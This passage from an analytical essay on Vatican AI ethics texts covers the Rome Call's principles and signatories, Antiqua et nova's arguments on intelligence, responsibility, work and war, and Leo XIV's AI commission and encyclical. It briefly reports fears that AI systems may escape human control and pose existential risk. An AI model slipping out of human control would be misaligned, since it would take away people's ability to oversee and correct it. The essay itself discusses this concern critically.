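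The delegation also quoted Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* to argue that ethical judgement must cover a system's design as well as its uses. It held that technology is never neutral, because designers and funders build their priorities into what a system measures and ignores. A scientific panel cannot meet this request by itself, because researchers can test whether a system discriminates or fails, but evidence alone cannot establish which view of the human person its designers should adopt. The panel was due to present its first annual report at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva the following month, and the Holy See hoped that its findings would inform governments' discussions there.

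## The Rome Call and Antiqua et nova

Vatican bodies had published two general texts on AI ethics before the Paris summit. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, launched in February 2020, is a voluntary pledge that companies, universities and religious leaders can sign. *Antiqua et nova* (Latin for "old and new") is a teaching document that two Vatican departments published on 28 January 2025, two weeks before the Paris statement. The Rome Call's wording is closer to that of the Paris statement, while *Antiqua et nova* contains the reasoning behind Francis's request for human control.

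### The principles of the Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Holy See's institute for bioethics, signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government. The president of the European Parliament attended, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The Secretariat of State was not an original signatory.

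The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) covers ethics, education and rights. Under ethics, the signatories begin with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights' principle that all people are born free and equal in dignity. They ask that AI include everyone, serve the good of humanity and of each person, and protect the planet. They also say people must know when they are dealing with a machine. Under education, they call for curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, and for offline services for older people during the digital transition. Under rights, they propose a "duty of explanation", so that people can learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision and the purpose of the system. They also want new regulation of technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

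The signatories use the word "algor-ethics" for building ethical principles into a system from the start of its design. They define it by six principles:

- **Transparency:** AI systems must in principle be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** AI must take everyone's needs into account, so that all can benefit.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- **Impartiality:** AI must not create bias or act on it.
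- **Reliability:** AI systems must work reliably.
- **Security and privacy:** AI systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

These definitions are loose. The one for reliability is circular, and none includes a test that a product could fail. The organisers' summary of the Rome Call, *The call*, is stricter in two places. It requires systems to be "understandable to all", not just explainable in principle. It also replaces "responsibility" with "accountability", which it defines as someone always taking responsibility for what a machine does. This is closer to what Francis asked of the Paris summit, but it is not in the text that Microsoft and IBM signed in 2020.

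### Who has signed, and what it costs them

In April 2021 Pope Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit whose work includes promoting the Rome Call. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023, according to the foundation's *Mission Report* (2024). The Catholic periodical Light of Truth reports that Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England. A meeting of eleven world religions in Hiroshima in July 2024 added sixteen signatories, by the Rome Call organisers' count. No current total of signatories has come to light.

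The technology companies Cisco and Qualcomm have also joined, and Salesforce signed on 27 October 2025, according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). At the launch, Fortune (2020) noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon were missing. The academy named none of them in 2025, although it did not present its list as complete. Some recent signatories are much smaller, such as a school in Dallas and the Roya Institute for Global Justice, which the Rome Call organisers listed in January 2026.

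The Rome Call's *Join Us* requires organisations to make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them to potential signatories, report on their initiatives and publicise the Rome Call. They must not have policies incompatible with it. In return, they join a network and appear on the website. The conditions include no outside audit, reporting deadline or penalty for breaking the pledge, so the organisers rely on signatories' own reports.

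A company can therefore gain good publicity while giving up little. On the day of the launch, Fortune wrote that critics might describe the Rome Call as vague, impractical and lacking enforcement. It added that Microsoft and IBM already belonged to the Partnership on AI, which had its own ethical principles and which some critics accused of using its influence to weaken regulation. The Rome Call is less open to that accusation, because its signatories agreed that legal regulation is indispensable in some cases. Critics can hold a signatory to that statement if it later lobbies against such laws.

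The organisers do not appear to have answered these critics directly. The closest reply came from Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the academy's president, when Salesforce signed. He said that the Rome Call was "not just a matter of stating abstract ethical principles" but of putting ethics into practice, and that large companies have the resources and expertise to do this from the design stage. He is right that developers have more influence over design than the Church does, but on the public evidence the critics have the better case. He gave no example of a product that a signatory had changed or withdrawn because of the pledge. The academy had also said, in a statement that the FAO published for the first anniversary, that more developed ethical reflection was needed to make the commitment "truly incisive".

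### The argument of Antiqua et nova

The note comes from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which is responsible for Catholic teaching, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Francis approved it on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication, but it has less authority than an encyclical, which a pope issues in his own name. The heads of the two dicasteries signed it with two of their secretaries, including Bishop Tighe, who attended the Paris summit two weeks later.

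The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) has 117 numbered paragraphs. The dicasteries wrote it especially for those who pass on the faith, including parents, teachers, priests and bishops, but also for anyone who thinks technology should serve people (paragraph 5). *AI and the Vatican* explains that, unlike many notes from the doctrinal office, this one does not aim to correct errors of doctrine. Alexander Filipović, in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of earlier statements by the pope and Vatican authorities. That makes it a good guide to what the Holy See already thought about AI in early 2025.

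*Antiqua et nova* begins by arguing that AI researchers use the word "intelligence" in a functional sense (10–12), in which a system is intelligent if it produces the right responses, regardless of how it does so. Its example is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The document argues that this definition is too narrow because it ignores emotions, creativity, and moral and religious sensibility. It concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

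*Antiqua et nova* then describes human intelligence as embodied, relational and directed to truth. Body and soul form a single nature, and the mind does not normally know anything without the body (16–17). People learn with and through others (18). They also want to know why things are as they are, even when the answer has no practical use, and for Christians this search leads to God (21–23).

AI has no body or life of its own to learn from, so it relies on computation and large datasets, which include records of human experience (31). *Antiqua et nova* argues that people can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in ways that no device working only with data can match (33). It also warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as equivalent is morally dangerous, since people might then value one another for the work they can do. It holds that an unconscious patient has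 as much dignity as anyone else (34).

The dicasteries conclude from this that only people can be morally responsible, because only people can make free decisions, follow their conscience and accept the consequences (39). Humans must keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and there must be accountability at each stage (44). The dicasteries accept that this is difficult in practice, since it is hard to trace how a complex neural network reached a result. They also warn that people may lose some control over AI as models become better at learning independently (45). Users share responsibility with developers, and regulation should keep companies and other legal entities accountable (46).

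The claim that AI cannot think is the weakest part of the argument in *Antiqua et nova*. In a footnote to paragraph 10, the document says that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would still be merely functional. This view rests on a definition of intelligence and not on evidence about AI, so no achievement by a machine could count against it. Philosophers who define mental states by what those states do would reject the definition, and *Antiqua et nova* does not answer them in any detail. It is more cautious in paragraph 32, which says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment.

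The conclusion about responsibility in the Rome Call and *Antiqua et nova* is easier to defend because it does not require a belief in the soul. A court cannot usefully punish a program, and a company that could blame its software would have less reason to make it safe. Governments with no interest in Catholic theology could accept the conclusion on these grounds.

### Inequality, the environment, education and war

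*Antiqua et nova* says that AI could help organisations find people in need, but could also widen the digital divide and create new forms of poverty (51–52). It also warns that the few powerful companies that control the main applications could manipulate public opinion for their own benefit (53). The Paris signatories also wanted to avoid market concentration, but they presented this as a condition for innovation and did not mention this threat to democracy.

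The section on the environment is balanced but contains no figures. AI can help to forecast extreme weather and save energy, but the models and their hardware consume large amounts of energy and water (95–96). The dicasteries note that terms such as "the cloud" hide AI's use of these physical resources. They call for sustainable solutions and add that technology is not enough without a change in people's attitudes (97).

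On education, *Antiqua et nova* gives most weight to the relationship between teacher and student, which it says AI cannot replicate (79). It accepts that AI can give students quick feedback and individual support, especially where teaching resources are scarce (80). Its main concern is that many systems simply provide answers or write text for students, who then do not learn to reason for themselves (82). Its practical rule is that people should always be open about their use of AI (84). Openness would deal with cheating, but a student could openly rely on AI and still learn very little.

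*Antiqua et nova* argues that remote-controlled weapons make their users feel less responsible for the destruction. Autonomous weapons could also make war easier to start, contrary to the principle that it should be a last resort (99). The document repeats Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons (100), which the Holy See also made at the UN.

In the same section, *Antiqua et nova* reports that some AI researchers fear the technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and says this existential risk "demands serious attention" (101). The next paragraph, however, calls the misuse of AI by people with malicious intentions a more immediate and pressing concern.

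*Antiqua et nova* gives an incomplete account of existential risk because it presents the risk as an extension of autonomous weapons. Many researchers who worry about human extinction have in mind general-purpose systems that people can no longer control, which need not start out as weapons. The warning about control in paragraph 45 is closer to this concern, but the document does not connect the two passages. Even so, it goes further than the Paris statement.

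### Three kinds of text

*Antiqua et nova* is more specific than the Rome Call or the Paris statement, partly because the three documents have different purposes.

| | Rome Call | *Antiqua et nova* | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Voluntary pledge | Teaching document | Political statement |
| Origin | Pontifical Academy for Life, companies and public bodies | Two dicasteries, with the pope's approval | Governments |
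| Audience | Organisations and individuals willing to sign | Catholics and the wider public | Governments and international organisations |
| Force | Signatories report on their own work | Church teaching, with no legal force for states | Non-binding |
| Position on work | AI should support people, not gradually replace them | AI should assist workers, and replacing them should not be the goal | AI should benefit work, and observatories should study its effects |

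The Rome Call had to be acceptable to technology companies, and the Paris statement to a wide range of governments. *Antiqua et nova* needed agreement only within the Vatican, so it could criticise business practices that the other two texts do not address.

The Rome Call says technology should support human beings instead of gradually replacing them. The organisers' summary applies this to the workplace, but says only that AI should not have profit or the replacement of workers as its "sole goal", a condition almost any employer could meet by naming a second goal.

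*Antiqua et nova* accepts that AI can raise productivity, create jobs and free people for more innovative tasks (66). But it argues that companies often make workers adapt to the speed of machines, and that current approaches can reduce workers' skills and subject them to automated surveillance (67). It warns that if AI replaces workers, a few people may benefit while many become poorer (68). It also describes work as a source of personal growth and relationships (69), and says technological progress should not increasingly replace human work (70).

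Suppose a bank replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot to save money and shorten waiting times. The bank could satisfy the organisers' summary of the Rome Call, since profit is not its only goal. The dicasteries would object to the loss of work even if customers were happier. The observatories proposed in the Paris statement might study the effects on employment, but the statement would give nobody a reason to tell the bank to stop.

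The dicasteries take the clearest position, but they do not explain how an employer should decide when replacing a worker is acceptable. They welcome AI that takes over tasks and frees people for better ones, so they cannot mean that no job should ever disappear.

### Possible influence on the Paris statement

The Rome Call could have influenced the Paris statement, but the timing alone does not show that it did. The Rome Call had been public for almost five years, and the Italian government, one of its first signatories, voted for the Paris text as an EU member. However, transparency and inclusion were already common themes in AI ethics, so similar wording does not show that the drafters borrowed from Rome. The Paris statement acknowledges work on AI at eight international bodies and groups but does not mention the Rome Call.

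The note is an even less likely influence. The dicasteries published it only eight days before EU member states began voting on the Paris text. Vatican officials could have made the same points privately to French diplomats before then, but there is no public evidence that they did. The statement also lacks the note's most distinctive ideas, human dignity and people's responsibility for what machines do.

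Pope Francis had approved the note *Antiqua et nova* four weeks before the Paris statement, and he cited it in his letter to Macron, so the Holy See did not take its position from the statement.

### The commission and encyclical under Leo XIV

Several Vatican bodies were working on AI at the time of the summit. In May 2026 Leo XIV approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence to bring this work together. The National Catholic Register's *Vatican Sets Up Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the commission will coordinate the Holy See's response to AI, including the Church's own use of the technology.

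The commission has representatives from seven Vatican bodies, according to the Missouri Catholic Conference's *Pope Launches Vatican Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cardinal Michael Czerny's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development coordinates it for the first year (de Carvalho, *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on AI*, 2026).

Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican presented it ten days later. It is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical responding to the treatment of workers in the industrial economy. The choice of date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as a comparable social change.

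The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* identifies scope and authority as the main changes from the note. The dicasteries had analysed AI and laid the ethical groundwork, whereas Leo made it part of Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of doctrine on work, the economy and public life.

The Holy See's delegation quoted the encyclical at the UN in June 2026 to argue that technology is never neutral. *Antiqua et nova* had already made this argument. It says that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators (41), and it asks people to judge an AI system by its purpose, its methods and the view of humanity built into it (42). The encyclical gave this position more weight within the Church but created no new legal duty for governments or companies to follow it.
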